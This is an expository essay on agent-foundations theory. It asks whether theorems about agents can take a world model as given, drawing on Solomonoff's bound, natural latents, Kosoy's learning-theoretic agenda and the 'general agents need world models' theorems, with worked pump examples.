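The merging theorem doesn't limit how long opinions take to merge. It could be a billion years, so a theorist who wants to assume a reasonable model would like to know how much error comes first. For an ideal learner, the error is at most about 0.35 × K. This is Solomonoff's bound, and it follows from the same ratio p/q.

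Suppose each observation is a single bit. The Solomonoff prior gives a world with a K-bit program a weight of at least 2^(−K), so the ratio never exceeds 2^K. To measure how far one forecast is from the truth, we can use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the true probability divided by the forecast probability. The ratio p/q is a product of such quotients, one for each step, and logarithms turn products into sums. The expected divergences over all steps therefore add up to at most K ln 2. For a yes-or-no observation, the squared difference between two probabilities is at most half the divergence between them. This gives

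total expected squared error ≤ (K ln 2) / 2 ≈ 0.347 × K

Each step with an expected squared error above 0.01 (an error of about 0.1) adds more than 0.01 to this total. If K is 1,000, the total is at most about 347, so there can be at most about 34,700 such steps. At one observation per second, these steps add up to less than ten hours, however long the predictor runs.

The length K depends on the programming language, so learners who use different languages have different priors. Suppose describing the world takes 1,000 bits in the first learner's language, and the second learner needs an extra 2,000 bits for a program that interprets that language. The second learner's total error is then at most about 1,040. The squared difference between two forecasts is at most twice the sum of their squared errors, so the two learners' expected squared disagreements sum to at most about 2,770 over all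 time. They may disagree sharply at first, but their average disagreement approaches zero over a long enough run.

The bound limits how many bad steps there are, but not when they happen. Suppose a pump follows table A for its first million observations and table B after that. Its program is only a little longer than one that contains both tables, because writing down the number one million takes about 20 bits. A Solomonoff learner would probably forecast this pump very well for a million steps and then badly for a while. So even an ideal learner with a long record of accurate forecasts might later lack a reasonable model. A theorist who assumes that the agent has one assumes that no such switch is about to happen, or that the agent has already recovered from it.

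### Natural latents

Convergence results concern forecasts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start with two agents, Alice and Bob, who already make the same forecasts, and ask whether one can express its concepts in terms of the other's. Their answer illustrates what the given-model assumption can achieve, because the proof does not use any fact about how Alice and Bob learned their models.

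A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a model that helps to explain the observed ones. Suppose our pump has two valves from the same box. All the valves in a box come from one maker, who paints them either red or blue, and each valve has a random serial number. Let X₁ be everything Alice and Bob can observe about the first valve, and X₂ everything they can observe about the second. Alice's latent variable is the maker, and Bob's is a batch code on the delivery note, which he has never seen. Each of the two makers uses 100 codes, and they have none in common.

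Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions about the pair. The first, agreement on observables, is that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else, and both may be wrong about the valves, as long as they are wrong in the same way. The second, mediation, is that each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between the two valves, so someone who knows the latent's value learns nothing more about one valve by seeing the other. The maker satisfies this assumption because it explains why the colors match and the serial numbers are unrelated. The batch code does too, because it determines the maker.

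Alice's latent also has redundancy, a property that Bob's lacks. Either valve is enough to work out the maker, but neither reveals the batch code. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

The central theorem is that any latent with the mediation property determines any latent with the redundancy property. In the exact case, the proof starts from mediation: given a value of Bob's latent, the two valves are independent, so anything we read off the first valve is independent of anything we read off the second. By redundancy, we can read Alice's latent off either valve, and the two readings always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. So for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's latent has just one value, which in this example means that each batch code belongs to exactly one maker.

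It follows that if Alice's latent is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, provided that he meets the two assumptions. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can use the first valve itself as his latent, because once someone knows everything about that valve, the other valve cannot tell them more about it. For the guarantee to hold in this case, Alice's latent must be a function of the first valve. By the same argument it must be a function of the second, and together these requirements amount to redundancy. So a latent of Alice's that satisfies mediation comes with the guarantee if and only if it is natural. Without the mediation requirement, Alice could pick a constant, which is a function of everything but explains nothing.

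The theorem guarantees a function in only one direction. Alice's maker is a function of Bob's batch code, but the batch code is not a function of the maker, because each maker uses 100 codes. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the agents have the same concept under different names. Even then, Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate would have to find out which words refer to which latents.

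Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem also has an approximate form. It measures errors in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and an outcome that is certain has none. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

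The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent for anyone who knows the bias. The first median satisfies redundancy only approximately, because the first batch determines it exactly but the second batch, which usually reveals it, may not if the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch is still uncertain about the first median by 0.058 bits. A rough calculation explains this number. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is about that close to one half. This happens about 6% of the time and leaves about one bit of uncertainty. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias is uncertain about the median by at most the mediation error, here zero, plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits.

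Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate natural latents to be common in the physical world. Their standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, any two well-separated regions give almost the same temperature reading, and once we know the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one region tell us almost nothing about those in the other. But some pairs of observables have no natural latent, and the theorem then gives Alice no guarantee.

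### When the forecasts do not match exactly

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still requires exact agreement on observables. Learners with finite data will hardly ever agree exactly. Our two pump owners, for example, were still 0.014 apart after ten flushes. Merging of opinions brings their forecasts as close together as we like, but it does not make them equal at any particular time.

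*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that nearly equal forecasts can fail to produce nearly equivalent latents, and their 2025 paper still assumes that the forecasts are exactly equal. In the 2024 counterexample, a channel carries a message of one million random bits. In one possible world, the output always equals the input. In another, the channel is broken and the output is a million random bits unrelated to the input. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, Bob is almost certain that it is broken, and each gives the other possibility a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰.

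For Alice, the message is an approximate natural latent, because it explains why input and output match and she can read it off either of them. For Bob, nothing needs explaining, so an empty latent is approximately natural. The errors in both cases are about a billionth of a bit. The KL divergence between the two agents' forecasts is about 50 bits in either direction, yet their latents differ by a million bits. The example therefore rules out any general theorem that a small divergence, relative to the system's size, guarantees similar latents.

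The example of Alice and Bob is less damaging to the case for taking the world model as given than it first appears. Fifty bits is small next to a million, but the two agents disagree almost as much as two agents can, since Alice thinks the output will almost certainly match the input and Bob thinks it almost certainly won't. Agents whose opinions have merged in Blackwell and Dubins's sense cannot disagree like this, because merging brings their probabilities close together for every event. Wentworth and Lorell themselves suggest that a different measure of closeness might be better.

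Under the stricter measure, the valve example still works when Alice and Bob disagree slightly. Suppose Alice is certain that the two valves have the same color, and Bob's probability for any event involving the valves is within 0.01 of hers. Bob then gives a probability of at most 0.01 to the colors being different. By a standard inequality, once he has seen one valve, his uncertainty about the color of the other is at most 0.081 bits. The theorem allows redundancy errors of this kind. With an error this size, it implies that someone who knows Bob's latent has at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty left about the color of the first valve, and hence about Alice's concept.

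The limit is weaker for larger concepts. If Alice's latent contained a million bits instead of one, the same disagreement of 0.01 could add up to 10,000 bits to the redundancy error. So Alice and Bob need to agree more closely when the concept carries more information. Their agreement depends on how much data they have seen and how well they learn from it. The proof of the theorem does not involve learning, but anyone applying it to two real agents has to show that they have learned enough.

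Another repair that Wentworth and Lorell tried is to build each latent by a fixed procedure, which takes each observable in turn and draws a new value for it at random, given all the others. In the channel example, the latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. In an addendum, they proved a version of this for any two distributions, with a bound that weakens as the number of observables grows.

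A commenter on the post questioned whether a realistic agent would ever be in Alice's position. People with two incompatible theories of a system usually keep a separate set of concepts for each and then try to find out which theory is right, rather than averaging the theories and looking for concepts that suit the average. If Alice and Bob worked like this, both would have the message and the empty latent available from the start, so each could understand the other despite their opposite bets.

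*Natural Latents* describes models that are already complete, but an agent that is still learning has a mixture of hypotheses whose weights keep changing. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves that if a latent is approximately natural for the mixture, and small changes in the weights do not affect the size of its errors, then it is also approximately natural for each hypothesis separately. The agent could therefore keep the concept whichever hypothesis proved correct. However, the error for a single hypothesis can be as large as the mixture's error divided by that hypothesis's weight. This limit is twice the mixture's error for a hypothesis with a weight of one half, but a thousand times the mixture's error for one that the agent has almost ruled out, with a weight of 0.001. The theorem therefore guarantees little about whether the agent's concepts would still apply if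 such an unlikely hypothesis turned out to be true.

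## The case for keeping learning in the theory

The theorem about natural latents applies to two real agents only if both have learned enough, and it does not specify how much data or time that takes. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, makes such questions central to her theory of agents. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a program for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She hopes the theory will let researchers prove that an AI design is aligned under stated assumptions, leaving only those assumptions to check.

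Kosoy and Altair both want theorems about agents in general, people included, and both doubt that experiments can replace such theorems. Like Altair, Kosoy leaves most of the theory of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) to others. She does so because academics already give it plenty of attention and because a breakthrough might make AI much more capable. She adds that the second reason might also apply to some other parts of her program, but she still builds her theory on learning.

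### Agents that start in ignorance

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of its world, and uses them to make long-term plans. Dovetail's ideal agent, by contrast, may have had its model from the start. By Kosoy's definition, an agent has to build its model, starting in ignorance and updating on observations, so a theory of agents has to cover which facts they can learn and how fast.

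Kosoy also endorses the hypothesis that learning captures most of what people mean by thinking, and considers recent progress in AI strong evidence for it. That progress shows that learning is an effective way to build capable systems, but not that every question about a capable system depends on how the system learned.

Her agenda contains a more general argument. If designers don't understand some aspect of agency, their AI either lacks it and is probably too weak to protect people from dangerous AI, or has it for reasons nobody understands and is probably misaligned. If this is right, somebody in the field has to study learning, but the argument gives no reason to put learning into every theorem.

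### When an agent has learned a fact

Kosoy proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behavior is optimal given that fact. In our pump example, the best response to a jam is flushing in world A and driving in world B. An agent has therefore learned that it is in world A once it flushes whenever the pump jams. It doesn't have to be certain, because flushing looks better as soon as the weight it gives to A exceeds one half.

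A single successful flush raises that weight from 0.5 to 0.8, but two failures would then lower it to 0.2, and the agent would go back to driving. Learning which hypothesis is true therefore means converging to the best behavior for the true one. The agent doesn't know the true hypothesis in advance, so it must converge whichever hypothesis is true. A proof of this is a frequentist guarantee, meaning it shows that the learner does well in every world of a class, not only on average over them.

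This definition suggests that a "reasonable" world model could also mean one good enough that an agent planning with it does nearly as well as an agent that knows the truth. The agent that was wrongly convinced it was in world C, where flushing hardly ever works, fails this test because it never learned that flushing clears jams, even though all its forecasts were accurate. The definition also doesn't require the model to include facts that don't affect what the agent should do, such as the pump's color.

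A Bayesian agent can fail the test even though it acts optimally by its own prior. In world C, flushing clears a jam with probability 0.1 and driving does so with probability 0.2. Suppose the agent will run the pump for 900 steps and gives world C a probability of 0.999 and world A a probability of 0.001. In world C, flushing once instead of driving lowers the chance of a restart by 0.1, and a restart is worth about 3.3 units, so the agent loses about a third of a unit. If it discovered that it was in world A, it would gain at most about 200 units, but at a probability of 0.001 the expected gain is only 0.2. The agent therefore never flushes, and if it is in world A, it loses about 200 units.

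Suppose a second agent flushes at its first ten opportunities and keeps flushing afterward only if at least five of those flushes worked. It loses about one unit on average in world A and fewer than four in world C. Under the first agent's prior, the first agent is still better, with an expected loss of 0.2 units, but only the second agent does well in both worlds.

### Why Kosoy wants frequentist guarantees

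One of Kosoy's reasons is that such guarantees show which facts an agent can learn and how much data it needs. For example, if a safety plan relies on an AI learning human values, its designers need to know that the AI will have enough information to learn them in a practical amount of time.

She also points out that we live in only one world. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over a large collection of possible worlds, which may not even include ours, so it is unclear why it should do well here. A Bayesian could reply that an agent has only its prior to go on, and that our second pump agent wastes effort on something it should consider very unlikely. That is a good reply if the prior rests on evidence, but if the 0.001 was a guess, giving up four units to avoid losing 200 seems sensible.

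Kosoy's third reason is that evolution selected people for their success at things like gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they turned out to be reasonably good at writing code and designing rockets. She takes this as a hint that some frequentist guarantee is a key property of intelligent agents. It is only a hint, since one species is a small sample and people have also changed their surroundings to suit themselves. But no model that evolution supplied contained rockets, so a theory to explain this success would have to include learning, though a theory of what a trained rocket engineer will do next might not.

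### The password game

A world with a short description can be hard to learn for an agent that has to act, although Solomonoff's bound suggests it should be easy. In Kosoy's example, the agent sits at a terminal and types one bit at a time. After 40 bits, the terminal compares them with a fixed password. If they match, the agent enters a winning state, where it earns one unit of reward per step for as long as it chooses to stay. Otherwise, the terminal clears and the agent starts again with nothing.

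The description of this world is short. The password takes 40 bits and the rules perhaps 200, so the description's length K is about 240. The world's diameter D, the most steps an agent that knows the password needs to get from any state to any other, is also small. It is 79, because just after a wrong first bit the agent has to type 39 more bits to clear the terminal and then the 40 correct ones.

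The password game shows that no learner can guarantee that its regret over T steps is at most a polynomial in K and D multiplied by a quantity that grows more slowly than T. There are 2^40 possible passwords, or about 1.1 trillion, and each failed attempt eliminates only one. At one attempt per second, trying them all would take about 35,000 years, and an average search would take half as long. Each extra bit in the password adds one to K and two to D but doubles the length of the search, so the search time grows faster than any polynomial in K and D.

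For example, over 10^13 steps, K × D × √T is about 60 billion, but an agent that tries one password after another loses almost 9 trillion units on average.

In the same world, an ideal predictor would forecast failure with near certainty before each attempt, and it would be right until the attempt that succeeded. Its squared errors over the whole search would add up to about one. So the agent could have an accurate model of everything that happened to it for thousands of years and still earn no reward, because it lacked the 40 bits it needed to succeed.

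Kosoy blames the kind of guarantee one might expect, not the agent, since no agent could find a random password faster. The example is also a problem for the assumption that an agent has a complete world model, since a complete model would include the password. That assumption is reasonable if the agent has already read the password, but not if it has to guess it.

### Priors that an agent could use

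A real agent also has limited computing power. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore considers which priors allow an agent to approach optimal behavior in polynomial time, meaning in time that is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. The Solomonoff prior does not allow this, because no computer can calculate it. Limiting how long its programs may run typically makes the agent computable but still far too slow to use.

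The best-known feasible priors cover only Markov decision processes (MDPs) with few states. An MDP is a controlled Markov process with rewards. The pump has two states and two actions, so its table has four rows, each with one unknown probability. By a standard inequality, if the agent tries each row 1,337 times, all four of its estimates will be within 0.05 of the true values with probability 99%. The best policy for such a small table is easy to calculate.

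Some larger MDPs are also feasible to learn. In an MDP with linear features, the probabilities of the next states are weighted sums of a short list of features. If a pump's gauge has a million possible readings and the chance of a jam rises linearly with the reading, a learner only has to estimate two numbers. Kernel MDPs replace the list of features with a measure of how similar two situations are.

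Kosoy finds that all these priors have serious shortcomings. They require a world without traps, they usually don't favor simpler hypotheses, and they can't express sophisticated models of the real world. Altair's machine with 50 parts already has far too many states for a table. But if its parts don't affect one another, 50 separate two-state tables describe it completely, and an agent could learn them all at the same time.

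Kosoy is therefore looking for a language that builds large models out of small parts. One candidate has two operations, combining parts that don't interact and arranging processes in a hierarchy of time scales. Finding the best policy for a known model takes time polynomial in the length of the model's description in this language. In 2023, she still listed regret bounds for learning such a model as work to be done. Her funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* aims at a theory of how learners could use this kind of structure to exponentially reduce the data and computing time they need.

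### Simple models that no efficient learner finds

Even a small model and plenty of data may not be enough to make learning feasible, as the earlier example of a 128-bit cipher showed. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this argument to very simple kinds of rules. Anyone who knows a public key for the RSA cipher can encrypt random messages and label each one with the last bit of the original, so labeled examples are easy to produce. The rule that links encrypted messages to labels is also short, and whoever holds the secret key can apply it quickly. But an algorithm that learned from these examples to predict the labels even slightly better than chance would break the cipher.

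Kearns and Valiant showed that small finite automata can express rules as hard to learn as this one. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. So if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn every small automaton from random examples, whatever form its answers take. This limit applies to evolution, gradient descent and Bayesian updating alike. A theorist who assumes that an agent has the correct model because that model is simple may therefore be giving the agent a model it could never have found.

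These results concern the worst case and don't show that useful models of the real world cannot be learned. Kosoy told Petillo that training one neural network to imitate another is provably infeasible in some cases, but that networks often succeed on real problems. She infers that the real world has properties that make it learnable, or that networks are learning some hypothesis class that captures much of it. Nobody has a mathematical description of that class.

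The difficulty also depends on how the learner gets its data. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, algorithms can learn the automaton from the hard case with a polynomial number of queries if they can run it on inputs of their choice and receive a counterexample whenever they propose a wrong automaton.

### Predicting repetitive sequences

Automata also become learnable if the examples arrive in a suitable order. Suppose an automaton reads a position's number digit by digit and outputs the symbol at that position in a sequence. A learner that sees the sequence from the beginning gets an example for position 0, then position 1, and so on. Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that predicts such sequences with few mistakes when the automaton is small and reads the most significant digit first.

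She wants to find computable replacements for the Solomonoff prior that run efficiently, have provable limits on their mistakes, and eventually predict rich classes of sequences almost perfectly. Solomonoff's method doesn't run efficiently, and deep learning so far lacks provable limits on its mistakes. Some older statistical methods are efficient and have such limits, but the only fixed sequences they handle are periodic ones.

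The paper's main algorithm uses an idea from file compression. It cuts the sequence into pieces, each of which is either a new symbol or the longest stretch that has occurred before. While a piece is still growing, every earlier position from which it could be a copy votes for the symbol that came next there, and the algorithm predicts the symbol with the most votes. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the voters are wrong too, and they drop out. There are fewer than n voters at the start, where n is the length of the sequence, and at least one of them is right to the end of the piece. So the algorithm makes at most log₂ n mistakes within a piece, plus one on its first symbol. For m pieces, this gives

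mistakes ≤ m × (1 + log₂ n)

The Fibonacci word, for example, is built from the strings 0 and 01, with each later string joining the two before it: 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. Its first million symbols contain 29 pieces, so the algorithm makes at most 607 mistakes on them. It stores only a description of the pieces, which takes much less memory than a million symbols.

This guarantee is useful only for highly repetitive sequences. The pump jams at random, and random sequences break into many pieces. For a pump that the agent drives while it runs and flushes when it jams, the bound would allow mistakes on about half of all steps, while always guessing "running" would be wrong on only one step in nine.

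The paper also proves a general criterion for when a predictor that makes few mistakes exists. For any measure of complexity, the logarithm of the number of sequences up to a given complexity must grow roughly in proportion to that complexity. This resembles the formula for the pump's warning lights, in which the number of examples needed grew with the logarithm of the number of candidate lists. But the predictor in the proof has to consider every candidate sequence, which may take exponential time, so a class can meet the criterion even if it has no efficient predictor.

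Two sequels extend the method. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) covers automata that read the least significant digit first. It also introduces a broader complexity measure, for which Kosoy has an efficient predictor but no useful limit on the predictor's memory use. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) gives a narrower measure with a much faster predictor. Kosoy leaves open whether a faster predictor must cover fewer kinds of sequences.

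All three papers are about forecasting, so they don't show that an agent learns in Kosoy's sense, which requires good actions. Other recent work covers actions, in settings where a hypothesis describes the world only in part. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) improved an earlier regret bound for one such problem from quadratic to linear in the dimension of the hypothesis space.

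Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, added the first guarantee about computing time. For a special case in which linear equations link actions to average outcomes, they found a learner that runs in polynomial time and whose regret grows roughly as √T. Several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP.

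### Learning that never finishes

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan question the common habit of treating learning as the search for a solution to a task. On that view, a program learning backgammon can stop learning once it plays optimally. They recommend that researchers also treat learning as adaptation, and study agents that continually improve. Their argument is about solutions and optimal policies, not world models, but if an agent never finishes learning, a theorist has no finished model to assume.

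Their criticism also applies to Kosoy's approach. Her definition of learning requires convergence to optimal behavior, the kind of endpoint they want researchers to stop relying on. They ask whether regret is still a suitable measure without such an endpoint. Another of their complaints, closer to Altair's concerns, is that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. They want axioms and general laws for agents.

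One answer is that an agent can keep learning without ever changing its model. If flushing works in winter and fails in summer, a model that includes the season can stay fixed while its forecasts change. More generally, a Bayesian learner's initial mixture already specifies a forecast for every possible history. The pump learner that gives worlds A and B equal weights assigns probability 0.5 to the first flush working and 0.34 to the first two both working. If it didn't expect to learn from the first flush, the second number would be 0.25. A theorist could therefore take the initial mixture as the agent's world model and treat all later learning as a consequence of it.

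This works only for an agent that can represent all the possibilities from the start. If an agent can store only one success rate for flushing, it has to relearn that number every time the season changes, and no single value is a good model for the whole year. So whether there is a finished model to assume depends on how much the agent can store compared with how much its world can change.

### Learnability as a premise

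Someone who takes the world model as given can accept all these results. The results narrow the set of models an agent could have, and a theorem can take that restriction as a premise. Altair already does this informally when he requires models to be learnable from limited data in limited time. A theorist could likewise assume that no agent has learned to read RSA messages without the key. If RSA is secure, this assumption holds for every efficient learner, so the theorist doesn't have to specify a learner.

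Positive results about learning can be useful in the same way. After 1,337 tries of each row in the pump's table, an agent probably has a model with errors of at most 0.05. We can then start from such a model and prove a second theorem about what the agent will do with it. The second proof doesn't involve learning, so the theorem also applies to models from any other procedure that gives equally accurate estimates.

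But whether an agent could have a given model also depends on how the agent can get information. A 40-bit password is easy to learn for an agent that can read it and practically impossible for one that has to guess it. An automaton may be unlearnable from random examples but learnable from well-chosen questions. So the premise has to specify what data the agent had and what it could try, even if it leaves out the learning algorithm.

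More seriously, nobody can state the premise in full. The classes of worlds that researchers have proved learnable are too simple to describe ours, and the class that neural networks learn has no known description. A theorist who writes "any learnable model" may therefore be using a term that nobody can calculate, which is one of the errors Yudkowsky warns about. Replacing that term with a known class, such as small MDPs, makes the theorem precise but limits it to simple worlds.

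A theorem that starts from a finished world model also can't help answer questions about the learning period. When Kosoy asks whether an AI could learn human values within a practical time, she wants to know how long it will take to get a good enough model and what the AI might do before then.

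## Whether competence guarantees a world model, however it was learned

Nobody can yet state exactly which worlds an agent could learn, so a theorist who wants to leave learning out might start from what the agent can do, which is easier to observe. If every agent that performs well enough must have an accurate world model, a proof can assume good performance and conclude that the agent has such a model, whether it came from evolution, gradient descent or a programmer.

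### Selection theorems and the good regulator

Wentworth called results of this kind "selection theorems". In *Selection Theorems*, he asks what an agent's "type signature" is, meaning what kinds of things its goals and world model are and how they connect to each other and to the world. A selection theorem describes the agents that evolution, training or economic competition would favor in a broad class of environments. According to *Understanding Selection Theorems*, such a theorem typically assumes some parts of the type signature and derives others. The coherence theorems, for example, assume an agent that trades and derive its utility function. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) starts from a hypothetical selection theorem of Wentworth's, which would show that a system that behaves like an agent also has an agent's internal structure.

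Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made an early attempt to show that good performance requires a model. They studied regulators, systems that keep some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. They claimed in the title of their 1970 paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less. Richens and colleagues explain that, under several strong assumptions, it shows only that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, with one fixed action for each state. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model, but it could assign the same action to every state. If driving the pump were the best response whether it was running or jammed, a motor left switched on would count as a model of the pump, although it couldn't distinguish the two states.

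Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) cites criticism of the loose definitions of "model" and "goodness", and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. A better theorem would need a stricter definition of a model, and probably a harder task than keeping one quantity steady.

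### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues require a model to be approximately right about every state and action, and they set agents the harder task of achieving many different goals. They wanted to settle an old dispute about whether intelligent agents need models. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to it directly. Many successful AI systems are "model-free", meaning they learn what to do without building an explicit model.

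In their framework, a sub-goal is to take a certain action or reach a certain state, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the goal's depth, n, is the length of that sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

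For every goal up to depth n, an agent with a failure rate of δ must have at least 1 − δ times the highest chance of success that any policy could achieve. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The original theorem also requires the agent to observe the whole state and never randomize. It assumes that the world has fixed transition probabilities and finitely many states, all reachable from one another.

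### Recovering a probability from choices

Suppose we want to know how likely flushing is to jam a running pump. The true answer is 0.5, but we can only watch what the agent does. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

- flush now, and then have at most k of the next 50 flushes of a running pump jam it
- drive now, and then have more than k of those 50 flushes jam it

The first action only shows which alternative the agent has chosen. The agent then has to keep returning the pump to its running state and flushing it, and the number of jams is random, like the number of heads in 50 coin tosses.

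| k | Chance of at most k jams | Chance of more than k jams |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 23 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 26 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

As we raise k, an optimal agent drives until k reaches 25 and then flushes. Dividing 25 by the 50 attempts gives an estimate of 0.5. An agent with a δ of 0.1 must also switch at 25. If it flushed at k = 24, its chance of success would be 0.44, but it needs at least 0.9 × 0.56, or 0.50. An agent with a δ of 0.5 could switch anywhere from 23 to 27, so our estimate would be between 0.46 and 0.54.

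Richens and colleagues prove a bound for any transition probability p:

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for flushing the running pump and one for the outcome, and the first action adds another, so a goal with fifty attempts has a depth of 101. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075. The bound is looser than our direct calculation because it has to hold for all values of p, n and δ.

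We could recover the pump's entire table by repeating the procedure for each state, action and outcome. The proof requires the agent to be good only at about n either-or goals for each transition, not at every goal of depth n. Even a poor agent is enough if it can handle long goals. An agent with a δ of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, gives the same bound of 0.075 at a depth of 901.

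The bound is weak for rare events. If an action causes a disaster one time in a thousand, then with a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101 the error can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the true probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's premise while treating the disaster as impossible, even though rare disasters might be what a safety engineer most wants it to know about.

### Agents that only look one step ahead

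A second theorem shows that some competent agents need no model. A myopic agent pursues only goals it can achieve at the next step. To be optimal, it only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. If its goal is to have the pump running at the next step, it drives a running pump and flushes a jammed one. It would make the same choices if flushing cleared jams with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8, because driving clears them with probability only 0.2.

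Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent's choices put no limit on any single transition probability. They consider a world in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is optimal there, so any set of choices is compatible with any value of the probability. The choices do reveal an order, for example that flushing clears jams at least as often as driving, but not how often either works.

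The same difficulty affects an agent that has a single goal of its own. Suppose it wants only to keep the pump running, and does so by driving while the pump runs and flushing when it jams. This policy would be optimal under many different tables. The recovery procedure works only if we can give the agent one goal after another and it pursues each of them. An AI system that follows instructions fits this condition better than an animal does.

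### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of recorded random behavior. They then gave the agents goals of various depths and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

| Training steps | Mean error at depth 10 | At depth 50 | At depth 600 |
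|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from agents whose average performance was good. This is encouraging because few real agents would meet a worst-case requirement.

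However, the agents were model-based. Each learned an explicit transition table from its data and planned with it. The recovery procedure had no access to that table, so the experiment shows that a model an agent already has can be recovered from its choices. It does not test whether an agent trained without a model ends up with one. The experiment also shows how much the result depends on learning. With 500 training steps, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly reduced the error, probably because the procedure was accurately recovering the agents' own mistakes. Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude on their poster for *General agents need world models* that there is "no model-free path to AGI". The theorem supports that conclusion for agents that meet its premises, but the experiment adds little support.

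### Agents that randomize

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, Dovetail, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to worlds they cannot fully observe.

For agents that randomize, his theorem requires δ to be below one half. Suppose the two alternatives in a query succeed with probabilities q and 1 − q. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin succeeds with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. No agent can succeed with probability greater than one, so the coin-tosser always does at least half as well as the best agent. Its δ on these queries is therefore at most 0.5, even though it knows nothing about the pump.

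Below that threshold, the agent must favor the likelier alternative whenever the two chances are far enough apart, and the point where its preference changes gives an estimate of p. The estimate is less accurate than for a deterministic agent. With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, Cifuentes's error bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent. He compares this with tests for prime numbers, where a randomized method can use simpler mathematics than an efficient deterministic one.

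### Agents that cannot see the state

The extension to partial observation is more surprising. Suppose the pump is behind a wall, and the agent can't tell whether it is running. Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds, even if every state looks identical to the agent.

Cifuentes's proof works because the goals refer to the true states and set no deadline. An agent that drives and flushes at random will eventually have flushed a running pump 50 times, though it won't know when. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without realizing it. Moving at random is an optimal way to pursue either alternative, so only the first decision matters, and making it well requires knowing p.

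He also explains how the result could fail. If the goals referred to observations instead of hidden states, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. If slow success counted for less than fast success, moving at random might no longer be optimal, and the theorem might be false.

The blind pump operator also shows that the theorem doesn't cover how an agent becomes competent. An agent that always receives the same observation cannot learn p from its observations, however long it runs. It could meet the theorem's premise only by luck or with outside help. For instance, a trainer who could see the pump might reward the right first choices, or a designer might write in the value of p. The theorem is still true of an agent that became competent in any of these ways.

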